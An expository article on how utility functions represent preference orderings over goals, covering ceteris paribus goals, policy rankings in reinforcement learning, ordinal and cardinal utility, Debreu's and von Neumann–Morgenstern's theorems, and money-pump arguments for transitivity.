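# Utility functions as preference orderings: how an agent ranks one goal above another

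## What does it mean to prefer one goal to another?

In decision theory and economics, a preference is a comparison in which an agent, such as a person, firm, animal or computer program, rates one option at least as highly as another. A utility function assigns each option a number, with higher numbers for options the agent rates more highly. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists also use both ideas to describe an agent's goals, meaning what it is trying to bring about. Writers often give each of two goals a score, sometimes called happiness, and conclude from the scores that the agent strictly prefers one goal to the other. The meaning of that conclusion depends on what a goal is and what the agent is comparing.

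### The basic terms

An agent ranks outcomes. An outcome is everything the agent cares about that results from a choice. In *Preferential Semantics for Goals*, a paper on automated planning, Wellman and Doyle (1991) allow an outcome to be either the state of the world after a plan has run or the whole sequence of states over the agent's lifetime. An outcome described as a sequence of events over time is called a history. Either way, the description has to be detailed enough to distinguish any two results that the agent cares about and that its actions might affect.

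The basic relation between outcomes is weak preference. An agent weakly prefers A to B when it finds A at least as good as B. It strictly prefers A to B when it weakly prefers A to B but not B to A. It is indifferent between them when it weakly prefers each to the other. *Preferences and Utility*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, also defines strict preference and indifference in terms of weak preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats strict preference and indifference as the two fundamental concepts, but notes that logicians usually start from weak preference for convenience.

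An agent's preferences are usually assumed to be complete and transitive. Completeness means that, for any two outcomes, the agent weakly prefers at least one to the other. Transitivity means that an agent who weakly prefers A to B, and B to C, also weakly prefers A to C. Preferences that meet both conditions rank all outcomes in a single order, with ties allowed. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) contrasts someone who would be equally satisfied with an apple or a banana with someone who cannot compare justice and mercy at all. The first person has judged the options to be tied, while the second has no preference, which completeness rules out.

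A utility function *u* represents the ordering if *u*(A) > *u*(B) exactly when the agent strictly prefers A to B, and *u*(A) = *u*(B) exactly when it is indifferent. If an agent ranks A above B and B above C, the values 3, 2 and 1 represent its ordering, and so do 100, 2 and −5, because only the order of the numbers matters. Assigning numbers whose sizes are also meaningful requires more information than a ranking provides.

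A payoff is a different sort of number. It belongs to a single step of a history, whereas a utility belongs to the whole outcome. Payoffs are the usual currency of reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical signals, and there they go by the name of rewards. One reason to use them is that some processes never end, and an agent that waits for the utility of the final state may never get there, as the same textbook's section *Decision Processes* explains. But a string of payoffs is not yet a utility. Poole and Mackworth (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence 3e, Lecture 12.3*, ask what utility one should assign to a sequence of payoffs *r*₁, *r*₂, *r*₃ and so on, and list the total, the long-run average and the discounted sum:

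V = *r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + γ³*r*₄ + …

The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies a payoff's weight once for each step of delay.

The rule for combining payoffs can reverse a ranking. Suppose one history has payoffs 2, −1, 0, 4 and another has payoffs 3, 0, 0, 0. Without discounting, the totals are 5 and 3, so the agent prefers the first history. With a discount factor of γ = 0.5, the totals are 2 and 3, so it prefers the second, although no payoff has changed. This is why *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) counts γ as part of the objective. At γ = 0 only the immediate payoff matters, and *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls such an agent completely myopic.

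The last term, policy, means a rule for what the agent does in each situation. In Bowling and colleagues' version, a policy takes the history so far and the latest observation and returns a probability for each available action. The policy and the environment together determine how likely each history is.

### Three things the sentence can mean

"The agent prefers goal A to goal B" can mean any of the following:

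- The agent would rather achieve A than achieve B.
- The agent would rather have A as its goal than have B as its goal.
- The agent ranks policies that serve A above policies that serve B.

An agent can prefer one outcome to another but rank the policies that pursue it lower. Most people would rather win a lottery jackpot than earn a month's wages, but policies for winning the jackpot, such as spending the rent on tickets, rank far below policies for earning the wage because they almost never work. An agent can also prefer achieving one goal but be better off pursuing another. A runner may prefer a three-hour marathon to a four-hour one and still be better off aiming for four hours, if training for three would injure her.

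An agent can have preferences about its own goals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses second-order preferences, which are preferences about one's own preferences. For example, an addict may prefer not to prefer smoking. Such a preference can be stated only if the description of an outcome includes what the agent wants in that outcome. It is a separate question whether an agent that could choose its own goals would act on such a preference.

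Wellman and Doyle make a related distinction between two roles a goal plays in planning systems. It marks some state as desirable, and adopting it commits the planner to pursuing that state. Their account deals only with desirability, so it covers what it is better to achieve but leaves open what it is better to commit to.

### Goals with all else equal

Planning programs of the time treated a goal as a condition that a state of the world either satisfies or does not. This gives a planner no basis for choosing between two plans that both reach the goal, and no guidance when no plan does. A quick fix is to assign success a higher number than failure. This would be enough if there were only two possible outcomes.

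Wellman and Doyle reject the two-number account using the "hungry monkey", a familiar planning problem in which the goal is to have bananas. Outcomes with bananas differ in how long the monkey took to get them, how good they are, whether it slipped on a peel along the way, and even whether it wins the state lottery ten years later. As a result, many outcomes with bananas are worse for the monkey than many without. A monkey that considers only whether it gets bananas will often choose badly, yet under the two-number account, none of those choices is wrong.

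Doyle, Shoham and Wellman (1991) proved in *A Logic of Relative Desire* that an agent with several independent goals cannot make trade-offs between them if every outcome that satisfies a goal must be at least as good as every outcome that fails it. Doyle and Wellman (1994), in *Representing Preferences as Ceteris Paribus Comparatives*, give the example of choosing a job when the goals are high pay and short hours. A job with high pay and long hours must be at least as good as one with low pay and short hours, because only the first satisfies the pay goal. But the second must also be at least as good as the first, because only the second satisfies the hours goal. The agent therefore has to be indifferent between them, whatever it actually thinks about money and leisure. It can rank outcomes only by whether they meet all, some or none of its goals.

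Wellman and Doyle's own definition is weaker. A goal is a proposition that the agent prefers to its negation, all else being equal. To make "all else" precise, they describe each outcome by a list of attributes, called a framing, in which one attribute records whether the proposition is true. The proposition is a goal in that framing if, for every setting of the other attributes, the outcome in which it is true is at least as good as the outcome in which it is false, wherever both outcomes exist. It is a strict goal if at least one of these preferences is strict. Circumstances can therefore make the agent indifferent to a goal but never averse to it. Having bananas is a goal if the monkey is never worse off with them when the time spent, the peel and the lottery are all the same. Doyle and Wellman credit the idea to the philosopher G. H. von Wright, who in 1963 based a logic of preference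 on comparisons with other things equal.

But whether a proposition counts as a goal can depend on which attributes are used to describe the outcomes. Wellman and Doyle take three propositions about a person: she is wearing a raincoat, she is out in the rain, and her dog has no fleas. She prefers that her dog have no fleas and that she not be out in the rain. She prefers to wear the raincoat if she is out in the rain and not to wear it otherwise. If the attributes are just these three propositions, then staying out of the rain and having a flea-free dog are both goals, while neither wearing the raincoat nor leaving it off is one, which seems right.

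We can now replace the attribute "out in the rain" with two others, "wearing the raincoat and not out in the rain" and "not wearing the raincoat and not out in the rain". When she is not out in the rain, one of these is true, and putting the coat on or taking it off changes which one. So the coat can vary with everything else held equal only when she is out in the rain. She prefers wearing the coat in all of those comparisons, so wearing it is now a goal, even though her preferences have not changed.

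The new attributes look contrived, and some goals are unaffected by the choice of framing. Wellman and Doyle prove that if a proposition is a goal in a framing whose attributes can take every combination of values, it is a goal in every framing. The problem arises only for propositions that are good in some circumstances and bad in others. For any such proposition, there is a framing that makes it a strict goal and another that makes its negation a strict goal. Wellman and Doyle suggest building the condition into the goal ("if out in the rain, wearing a raincoat"), naming the deeper goal, which is to be dry, or considering only the outcomes in which it rains. *Reasoning With Conditional Ceteris Paribus Preference Statements* (Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues, 2013) develops the conditional approach into a graph that records which preferences depend on which circumstances.

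### When goals conflict

Suppose we know all of an agent's goals and nothing else about it. According to Wellman and Doyle, we can then infer that one outcome ranks at least as high as another if it satisfies every goal that the other satisfies and the two agree on everything the goals do not cover. This gives only a partial order, which leaves some pairs of outcomes unranked.

If our dog owner wears her raincoat whatever happens, her best outcome is being out of the rain with a flea-free dog, and her worst is being in the rain with a flea-ridden one. The other two outcomes are being out of the rain with fleas and being in the rain without them. Each meets a goal that the other misses, and the list of goals does not rank them. It also does not rank two outcomes that differ in whether she wears the coat. If the attributes can vary freely, the list implies no further rankings, because for any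 unranked pair, some complete orderings that fit all the goals place one outcome higher and others place the other higher. The list therefore does not determine which outcome she prefers when she can meet only one of two goals, which is when a preference *between* goals would be useful.

Doyle, Shoham and Wellman define what it means to desire *p* over *q*. An agent does so if it finds any outcome with *p* and without *q* at least as good as any outcome with *q* and without *p*, provided the two are otherwise alike. This makes precise the statement "the agent would rather achieve A than achieve B", but the statement has other possible meanings. As the Stanford Encyclopedia points out, preferring a dog to a cat may mean preferring a dog and no cat to a cat and no dog. For someone who already has a cat, it may mean preferring both animals to the cat alone. For someone who already has a dog,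 it may mean preferring the dog alone to both. Doyle, Shoham and Wellman's definition uses the first meaning. If the dog owner desires a flea-free dog over staying out of the rain, the definition ranks the previously unranked pair, so that getting wet with a flea-free dog is at least as good as staying dry with a dog that has fleas, other things being equal.

In general, no assignment of scores to goals can match all of these comparisons, even for an agent with a complete ordering of outcomes. Numerical order is transitive and complete, but the comparisons between goals may fail to be either. To see how transitivity fails, consider high pay, short hours, and the combined condition "high pay or short hours". Every job with high pay also meets the combined condition, so there is no pair of jobs on which either could beat the other, and the definition counts the two as level. The same goes for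 short hours. Transitivity would then require high pay and short hours to be level with each other, yet the agent may strictly prefer one of them. Completeness can fail because neither wearing the raincoat nor leaving it off is at least as good as the other in all weathers. Doyle and colleagues recover transitivity for simple conditions that are logically separate from one another, which is probably the case most people have in mind when they score goals.

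Goals do not always break into smaller goals. Someone planning a trip may prefer having both a flight and a hotel room to having neither, neither to a flight without a room, and a flight without a room to a room without a flight. The pair is then a goal, but neither the flight nor the room is a goal by itself. A planner that tries to get the flight because it is part of the goal assumes a preference for the flight alone, which the person does not have.

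### Goals as rankings of policies

An agent cannot hold everything else equal when it acts, because reaching a goal changes other things too. Wellman and Doyle warn that achieving a goal may therefore fail to improve the agent's expected utility. The agent actually chooses among plans or policies, with all their consequences.

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) ask what a task is when a designer, Alice, wants a learning agent, Bob, to perform one. In one example, a small grid contains a wall, a fire and a goal square, and the task is usually described as reaching the goal as quickly as possible. That description picks out the best behaviour, but it does not distinguish walking straight into the fire from standing at the start forever, and Alice surely cares about the difference. They propose that a task may be a set of acceptable policies, an ordering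 of policies, or an ordering of trajectories, which are histories of a fixed length.

In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) apply a distinction from linguistics to goals. "Rex chased the neighbor's cat" and "The neighbor's cat was chased by Rex" differ in form (syntax) but share a meaning (semantics). Abel and Ho argue that, similarly, payoffs are the form of a goal and a preference over policies is its meaning. A payoff of 7 has meaning only through a rule for combining payoffs across time and uncertain results, and through the ranking of policies that the combined values produce. Two utility functions that produce the same ranking therefore have the same meaning, even if their numbers differ.

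The distinction also covers goals that people state in words. On this view, eating out less and cooking at home more are roughly the same goal in two forms, though cooking more may be easier to plan with, since one can start from a dish rather than from all the restaurants to avoid. Changing a goal's form can also change its meaning by accident. Abel and Ho describe someone who wants to run the Boston marathon in under four hours and, to stay motivated, rewards herself whenever she improves on the previous day's time. If there is no penalty for slipping back, her best policy is to slip back and improve repeatedly. A matching penalty removes the advantage of this cycle. In this example, Abel and Ho treat the meaning as unchanged if the best behaviour stays the same. This test is looser than requiring the whole ranking of policies to stay the same, and it can miss large differences, as in the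 grid with the fire.

Bowling and colleagues object to defining a goal by behaviour, as a ranking of policies. If the goal already ranks the policies, an intelligent agent has little left to work out and only has to carry out the policy that defines the goal. They start with preferences over histories, which don't refer to any environment, and derive the ranking of policies from them. An agent weakly prefers one policy to another if, from some history length onward, it always weakly prefers the histories that the first policy tends to produce to those that the second tends to produce. An example from Abel and Ho's own paper seems to support treating the ranking as a consequence of the goal. A runner who wants to avoid injury learns that regular stretching helps, and she starts to stretch. Her ranking of policies has changed, but it would be odd to say that she has a new goal.

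Scores that come from two different goals have no common scale. Suppose the best policy for goal A earns 7 by A's payoffs and the best policy for goal B earns 4 by B's. If we multiply all of B's payoffs by ten, the ranking of policies under B stays the same, so B's meaning is unchanged, but its best score is now 40. Comparing 7 with 4 therefore doesn't show which goal the agent prefers. To determine that, we need a single ordering that ranks the outcomes of pursuing A and the outcomes of pursuing B together, and any scores we compare have to come from that ordering.

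## Does the comparison need numbers?

An agent can compare outcomes without scoring them. If it knows exactly what each action will lead to, it needs only a ranking of outcomes to choose. When the results are uncertain, the ranking usually doesn't settle every choice, and the sizes of the numbers assigned to outcomes begin to matter.

### Choices with certain results

An agent does not need numbers to choose well if it has finitely many options, knows the outcome of each, and ranks the outcomes completely and transitively. It only has to find an option that is at least as good as all the others. It can start with any option, compare it with the next, keep the better of the two, and carry on to the end of the list. Completeness ensures that every comparison has an answer, and transitivity ensures that the final option is at least as good as every option the agent rejected along the way.

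We can easily assign numbers to any finite ranking. Each option's score is the number of options it is at least as good as, including itself. If a job-seeker ranks job *a* first, *b* and *c* level behind it, and *d* last, the scores are 4, 3, 3 and 1. If *x* is strictly better than *y*, transitivity makes *x* at least as good as everything that *y* is at least as good as. The count for *x* also includes *x* itself, which the count for *y* does not, so *x* scores higher. Tied options are at least as good as exactly the same options, so they score the same.

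Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, build the numbers in layers instead. They give the worst options a 1, the worst of the remaining options a 2, and so on until every option has a number. The four jobs then score 3, 2, 2 and 1. In one of their examples, a customer in a cinema with 40 rows of 50 seats wants to sit as far back as possible and, within a row, as far to the left as possible. No two seats tie, so the layers number them from 1 to 2,000, and the seat in row *r* and column *c* gets 50*r* − *c* + 1.

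The counts and the layers represent the same ranking, and so do infinitely many other sets of numbers. If *u* represents a ranking and *f* is any increasing function, then *f*(*u*) represents it too, because *f*(*u*(*x*)) is greater than *f*(*u*(*y*)) exactly when *u*(*x*) is greater than *u*(*y*). So scores of 1, 2 and 3 for three goals give the same ranking as scores of 1, 2 and 100. The middle goal is halfway between the other two in the first set and almost level with the worst in the second, but neither spacing is a fact about the agent. Economists call such numbers ordinal utility. People do say things like "I like *a* much better than *b*", as Osborne and Rubinstein point out, but a ranking records only that they prefer *a*.

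Conversely, any assignment of numbers produces a complete and transitive ranking, because numerical order is complete and transitive. So with finitely many options, an agent has a utility function exactly when its preferences are complete and transitive. Some sensible-looking ways of forming preferences fail this condition. Suppose an agent judges three options by three criteria, which rank them from best to worst as *abc*, *bca* and *cab*, and prefers whichever option wins on at least two criteria. It then prefers *a* to *b*, *b* to *c*, and *c* to *a*. A utility function would have to satisfy *u*(*a*) > *u*(*b*) > *u*(*c*) > *u*(*a*), which is impossible.

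### Infinitely many options

Scoring each option by how many options it is at least as good as can fail when there are infinitely many options. In one of Osborne and Rubinstein's exercises, an agent ranks the positive whole numbers. It prefers any even number to any odd one, and the larger of two even or two odd numbers. Both 2 and 4 are at least as good as every odd number, so both get an infinite count, even though the agent prefers 4. No other whole-number scores would work either, because the scores of infinitely many odd numbers have to fit between the scores of 1 and 2. Fractions do work if each odd number *n* gets the score 1 − 1/*n* and each even number *n* gets 2 − 1/*n*.

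A weighted count works whenever the options are countable, meaning that we can arrange them in a list, even an endless one. We give the *n*th option on the list a weight of 1/2ⁿ and score each option by the total weight of the options it is at least as good as. The weights never add up to more than 1, so every score is finite, and the argument for the finite case still applies.

Georg Cantor showed in the nineteenth century that no list contains all the real numbers, so options that differ in continuous quantities such as money or time need a different treatment. The standard result, a theorem that Gérard Debreu published in 1954, adds a third condition, continuity, which means that if the agent strictly prefers *x* to *y*, it also strictly prefers every option close enough to *x* to every option close enough to *y*. If each option is a list of *n* real numbers, and the set of options contains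 the straight line between any two of its points, then every complete, transitive and continuous preference has a continuous utility function. More generally, the theorem holds for any space of options that is connected (it does not split into two separate open pieces) and separable (some countable set of its points comes arbitrarily close to every point).

Continuity is sufficient but not necessary. Someone who counts only complete hours of free time is indifferent between 1 hour and 1.9 hours but strictly prefers 2 hours to either. Her preferences jump at 2, so they are not continuous, yet the number of complete hours is a utility function for them. A complete and transitive preference has a utility function exactly when there is a countable set *Z* of reference options such that, whenever the agent strictly prefers *x* to *y*, some member of *Z* is no better than *x* and no worse than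 *y*. Given such a set, the weighted count works again. The score of *x* is the total weight of the members of *Z* that it is at least as good as, plus the total weight of those that it is strictly better than. If *x* is strictly better than *y*, it scores higher because the reference option between them counts toward at least one of these totals for *x* but not for *y*.

### A ranking that no real numbers represent

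An agent might care about safety and profit, each measured by a real number, and put safety first. For this agent, any gain in safety, however small, outweighs any loss of profit, and profit matters only when safety is equal. This is a lexicographic order, named after the way a dictionary orders words. In symbols, the agent strictly prefers (*x*₁, *x*₂) to (*y*₁, *y*₂) if *x*₁ > *y*₁, or if *x*₁ = *y*₁ and *x*₂ > *y*₂. The order is complete and transitive, but no real-valued utility function can represent it. Osborne and Rubinstein, who credit the result to Debreu, give a short proof.

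Suppose a real-valued function *u* did represent the order. For every real number *a*, the agent strictly prefers (*a*, 1) to (*a*, 0), so *u*(*a*, 1) is greater than *u*(*a*, 0). Between any two different real numbers lies a rational number, meaning a ratio of two whole numbers, so we can choose one between *u*(*a*, 0) and *u*(*a*, 1) and call it *q*(*a*).

If *a* and *b* are real numbers with *a* greater than *b*, the agent strictly prefers (*a*, 0) to (*b*, 1), because the first quantity decides. So *u*(*a*, 0) is greater than *u*(*b*, 1), and the whole gap for *a* lies above the whole gap for *b*, so *q*(*a*) and *q*(*b*) are different. Every real number would then have its own rational number. That is impossible because the rational numbers can be put in a list and the real numbers cannot, so no such function *u* exists.

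The cinema customer also has a lexicographic order, and numbers can represent it. Moving back one row adds 50 to a seat's score, while moving along a row changes it by at most 49, so the row always decides. No weight works like this when the quantities are continuous. Suppose we score outcomes as *w* times safety plus profit, for some large weight *w*. An outcome that is worse by 1/(2*w*) in safety and better by 1 in profit then scores higher, even though the agent ranks it lower. The agent's order also violates Debreu's continuity condition. The agent prefers (0.5, 1) to (0.5, 0), but the slightest reduction in the safety of the better option reverses the preference.

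Textbooks have sometimes missed this. Varma (1989), in *Where Utility Functions Do Not Exist*, criticises Fama and Miller for asserting that completeness and transitivity guarantee a utility function when each option is a list of real numbers. Varma notes that they don't, even when the options are amounts of a single good. The line has as many points as the plane, so we can pair amounts of the good one-to-one with points of the plane and rank the amounts by the lexicographic order of their points. The resulting preference would be bizarre but complete and transitive, and no utility function could represent it.

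The problem disappears if the scores do not have to be real numbers. Rizza uses larger number systems to obtain an uncountable family of very simple utility functions for the lexicographic order on the plane. Such systems can contain an infinitesimal ε, a positive number smaller than every positive real number, and safety plus ε times profit then gives the right order. The problem also disappears if the agent measures safety and profit to a fixed number of decimal places within fixed limits, because it then has only finitely many outcomes to rank. A physical agent is unlikely to need more precision. Still, the idealised agent can compare any two outcomes and choose from any finite menu even though no real-valued score represents its ranking, so comparing goals does not in itself depend on numerical scores.

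### When results are uncertain

Suppose a runner ranks three marathon results from best to worst: finishing in under three hours (A), finishing in three to four hours (B), and dropping out (C). If she starts at an easy pace, she is certain to get B. If she starts fast, she has an even chance of A or C. We can't tell from her ranking alone which pace she should choose.

Scores can settle the choice if the agent goes by expected utility, the average of the scores weighted by their probabilities. If A, B and C score 10, 6 and 0, the fast start has an expected utility of 5, which is less than the 6 for B, so she runs at the easy pace. If B scores 4 instead, the fast start has the higher expected utility, so she starts fast. Both sets of scores rank A above B and B above C, so her choice depends on the size of B's score relative to the other two, which the ranking doesn't include.

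An increasing transformation can therefore now change the agent's choice. Squaring the scores 10, 6 and 0 gives 100, 36 and 0. The order is unchanged, but the fast start now has an expected utility of 50, so the runner switches to it. Likewise, an agent with scores of 1, 2 and 3 is indifferent between the middle goal and an even chance of the best or the worst, but if the scores were 1, 2 and 100, it would give up the middle goal for any gamble between the other two that offered more than a one in 99 chance of the best.

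Some comparisons between risky options still need only the ranking. Almost anyone who prefers A to C would rather have a 60% chance of A and a 40% chance of C than the reverse. Some agents can even rank all risky options without scores. Osborne and Rubinstein describe a pessimist who judges each option by its worst possible result. She needs only the ranking of results, and she always takes B over the coin flip. But she is indifferent between dropping out for certain and a 99% chance of finishing in under three hours with a 1% chance of dropping out, because dropping out is the worst possible result of both.

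Another of their characters divides all results into good and bad and maximises the probability of a good one. This agent has a single goal, which each result either meets or fails. Its choices are those of an expected-utility maximiser that gives 1 to every good result and 0 to every bad one, even though its own rule assigns no scores. No set of scores fits the pessimist's choices once she ranks three or more results strictly. So a ranking of results is compatible with many ways of choosing under uncertainty, and only some of these amount to comparing expected scores.

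### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

Many economists of the early twentieth century held that utility was ordinal and that talk of its size had no scientific basis. *Preference*, a textbook chapter on decision theory, links this view to the positivist movement in science and philosophy. In 1926 the philosopher Frank Ramsey pointed out that an agent's choices under uncertainty reveal more about its utility function than just the order of the outcomes. The mathematician John von Neumann later rediscovered the idea, and in 1944 he and Oskar Morgenstern published a simpler version in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. That version became the foundation of modern expected utility theory.

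Their theorem concerns preferences over lotteries. A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each, and a certain outcome counts as a lottery with a single entry. If L and M are lotteries, *p*L + (1 − *p*)M is the lottery that leads to L with probability *p* and to M otherwise. Bowling and colleagues state four axioms, or conditions on the agent's preferences. The first two are completeness and transitivity, which now apply to every lottery and so demand far more than a ranking of the outcomes themselves. The other two are:

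- Independence: for any lotteries L, M and N and any probability *p* strictly between 0 and 1, the agent weakly prefers L to M exactly when it weakly prefers *p*L + (1 − *p*)N to *p*M + (1 − *p*)N.
- Continuity: if the agent weakly prefers L to M and M to N, there is a probability *p* at which it is indifferent between M and *p*L + (1 − *p*)N.

Bowling and colleagues illustrate independence with two weighted coins that have the same chance of heads. Both give chocolate on tails, but on heads one gives an apple and the other a banana. Someone who prefers an apple to a banana should prefer the coin that gives the apple, whatever the chance of heads, because the coins are otherwise identical. Continuity means that there is always a break-even point. This condition concerns probabilities, whereas Debreu's condition of the same name concerns options that lie close together.

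The pessimist breaks the last two axioms. She strictly prefers B to C, but she considers a lottery with any chance of C as bad as C itself. A lottery between A and C is therefore as bad as C to her until A is certain, when it becomes as good as A, so there is no break-even point at which it equals B. She also prefers A to C, yet she is indifferent between C for certain and a lottery with a 60% chance of A and a 40% chance of C. Independence would require her to strictly prefer the lottery, because the two options differ only in what happens in the 60% case.

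The theorem is that an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy all four axioms if and only if some function *u* gives each outcome a number so that the agent weakly prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has at least as high an expected utility. The function is unique up to the choice of zero and unit. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) contains a version in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. The logic is therefore not in doubt, and critics of expected utility have to reject an axiom, most often independence.

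### Building the scale

The proof, which Osborne and Rubinstein present for finitely many outcomes, also gives the numbers a meaning. Take the best and worst outcomes, and suppose that the agent strictly prefers the best. (Otherwise all outcomes are tied and each can score 0.) Every other outcome ranks between these two, so by continuity the agent finds it exactly as good as some gamble between them. The outcome's score is the chance of getting the best outcome in that gamble. If the runner is indifferent between a certain B and a 60% chance of A with a 40% chance of C, then A scores 1, B scores 0.6 and C scores 0.

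Each outcome must have only one such chance, so a higher chance of the best outcome has to be strictly better, and independence guarantees this. Let P be a lottery that gives the best outcome with probability *p* and the worst otherwise, and let Q be the same with a smaller probability *q*. By independence, P is strictly better than getting the worst outcome for certain. We can produce Q from P by keeping P with probability *q*/*p* and replacing it with the worst outcome otherwise, because the overall chance of the best outcome is then (*q*/*p*) × *p* = *q*. This replaces part of P with something strictly worse, so by independence again, P is strictly better than Q.

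The last step is to score lotteries. Take a training plan that gives the runner a 25% chance of A, a 50% chance of B and a 25% chance of C. She is indifferent between B and its reference lottery, a 60% chance of A and otherwise C. By independence, she is also indifferent between the plan and a version that replaces B with that lottery. The new version can only lead to A or C, and its overall chance of A is 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.55. So the plan is as good to her as a 55% chance of A and otherwise C, and it is worse than B for certain, which is as good to her as a 60% chance of A and otherwise C.

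The same argument works with more than three outcomes. We can replace every outcome in a lottery with its reference lottery, one at a time, until only the best and worst outcomes remain. The total chance of the best outcome is then the sum of each outcome's probability times its score, which is the lottery's expected utility. The agent prefers a higher chance of the best outcome, so it ranks lotteries by expected utility. This is true even if the agent never calculates anything. The argument assumes that the agent cares only about the overall probabilities, not about how many stages of chance produce them.

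### The zero and the unit

We chose 0 for the worst outcome and 1 for the best only for convenience. If we multiply all scores by a positive number α and add any number β, each lottery's expected utility changes in the same way, so the ranking of lotteries stays the same. Scores of 1, 0.6 and 0 therefore describe the same preferences as 10, 6 and 0, or 25, 17 and 5.

No other change is possible. Suppose *w* is another set of scores whose expected values also represent the agent's preferences. If an outcome *z* has score *v*(*z*) on the original scale, the agent is indifferent between *z* and a lottery with a chance *v*(*z*) of the best outcome. The two must then have equal expected utility on the new scale as well:

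*w*(*z*) = *v*(*z*) × *w*(best) + (1 − *v*(*z*)) × *w*(worst)

Rearranging gives *w*(*z*) = *w*(worst) + [*w*(best) − *w*(worst)] × *v*(*z*). Once we choose numbers for the best and worst outcomes, the agent's preferences determine the numbers for all the others.

Temperature works the same way. Celsius and Fahrenheit have different zeros and different-sized degrees, so calling 20 °C twice as hot as 10 °C is meaningless. But if one rise in temperature is twice another in Celsius, it is also twice the other in Fahrenheit. With the runner's scores, B is 60% of A on one scale and 68% of A on another (17 out of 25), so that ratio has no meaning. But the step from C to B is one and a half times the step from B to A on every one of these scales. Numbers of this sort are called cardinal utility.

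The two reference outcomes don't have to be the best and the worst. Suppose the runner prefers winning the race to A, and is indifferent between A for certain and a 25% chance of winning with a 75% chance of C. If A scores 1 and C scores 0, winning must score 4, because 0.25 × 4 = 1. The same method gives negative scores to outcomes worse than C. So a score doesn't show that the agent is indifferent to an outcome if it is zero, or that the agent suffers if it is negative.

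It is less clear what the steps on this scale measure. Suppose someone's scores for $0, $50 and $100 are 0, 0.6 and 1. She takes a certain $50 over a coin flip for $100. This might be because the second $50 would add less to her life than the first, or because she dislikes taking risks. The scores fit both explanations because they come from her choices between lotteries, which are the same either way. Osborne and Rubinstein show that an agent that maximises expected utility is averse to monetary risk exactly when its utility curve never gets steeper as the amount grows.

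Several founders of the theory warned against using the scale where there is no risk. *Expected utility* (2002) recounts that the statistician Leonard Savage cautioned in 1954 against confusing the scale with the older idea of utility in riskless situations. The economist Kenneth Arrow had called cardinal utility under certainty "a meaningless concept" in 1951. Peter Wakker, a decision theorist, later called using the scale for any decision under certainty disputable. The steps of 6 from C to B and 4 from B to A determine which gambles the runner will accept. Reading them as amounts of satisfaction adds an assumption that the theorem does not contain.

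### How much better, without numbers

If differences between scores come from choices between lotteries, it should be possible to describe them as preferences between lotteries and leave out the scores. Bowling and colleagues show how. Suppose we want to say that A beats B by as much as C beats D. In terms of utility, this means

*u*(A) − *u*(B) = *u*(C) − *u*(D)

Moving the negative terms to the other side gives *u*(A) + *u*(D) = *u*(B) + *u*(C), and halving both sides gives

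½*u*(A) + ½*u*(D) = ½*u*(B) + ½*u*(C)

A beats B by as much as C beats D exactly when the agent is indifferent between an even chance of A or D and an even chance of B or C, because the two lotteries then have the same expected utility. If A, B, C and D have utilities of 10, 6, 4 and 0, both lotteries have an expected utility of 5. If the agent strictly prefers the lottery with A and D, then A beats B by more than C beats D.

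Ramsey had used the same comparison without assuming that the agent is given probabilities. *Notes to Frank Ramsey* (MacBride and Marion, 2023) sets out the algebra. Instead of a coin, Ramsey used a proposition that the agent considers as likely to be true as false. The proposition is ethically neutral, meaning that the agent does not care in itself whether it is true. The agent's preferences also reveal this degree of belief. If the agent strictly prefers one prize to another, but does not mind which prize it gets if the proposition is true and which it gets if the proposition is false, it must consider truth and falsehood equally likely.

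Unequal differences work the same way. To say that A beats B by α times as much as C beats D, Bowling and colleagues change the weights in the lotteries. The agent must be indifferent between a lottery that gives A with probability 1/(1 + α) and otherwise D, and one that gives B with the same probability and otherwise C. For "twice as much", the first lottery gives a one-third chance of A and a two-thirds chance of D, and the second gives a one-third chance of B and a two-thirds chance of C. Bowling and colleagues then use this form to compare the value of a sequence of events with its value after a delay.

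Even a claim about how strongly an agent prefers one outcome to another can therefore be a claim about its preferences alone, as long as those preferences cover lotteries. If an agent ranks only outcomes that are certain, it has no preferences among lotteries. "A beats B by as much as C beats D" is then neither true nor false of that agent, unless some other kind of choice, such as a trade-off over time, gives the comparison a meaning.

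## What must be assumed for such numbers to exist, and what does it cost?

An agent's preferences must be complete, transitive, continuous and independent before we can score outcomes so that expected scores match its choices. Each of these axioms rules out preferences that some thoughtful people have. The usual defence of the axioms is that anyone who violates them could end up paying for something she could have kept for free. The sharpest disagreement is about completeness, which several arguments for the other axioms assume.

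### Transitivity

Transitivity rules out preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. The best-known argument against such a cycle is the money pump, a series of trades that brings the agent back to where it started with less money. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) retells an example from 1955 in which a dean offers a candidate three contracts. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, B an associate professorship at $5,500, and C an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate prefers A to B and B to C, because the more prestigious post pays only slightly less. But he prefers C to A, because the $1,000 difference in pay outweighs the prestige. He starts with A and pays the dean $20 for each swap, exchanging A for C, then C for B, then B for A. He ends up with his original contract and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the cycle.

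The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that arguments like this assume the agent can combine the goods with money, and that there is always some amount it would pay for a swap it prefers, however much it has already paid. Both assumptions are reasonable for contracts and dollars. A more serious problem is that the candidate can avoid being exploited if he knows all the offers in advance. He can see that if he accepts B, he will go on to pay for A and end up with A and $60 less. He prefers C with only $20 less, so he stops at C, which he wanted more than A.

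Gustafsson therefore changes the order of the offers. The dean first offers to let the candidate keep A for $20 and make no more offers. If the candidate refuses, the dean offers to swap A for B for free, and if he refuses that too, to swap A for C for free. The candidate reasons backwards from the last offer, where he would take C. Refusing B therefore means getting C, so he would take B at the second offer. Refusing the first offer therefore means getting B, so he pays the $20 if A is worth over $20 more to him than B. He could have kept A for free by refusing all three offers, but he knows he would accept the second.

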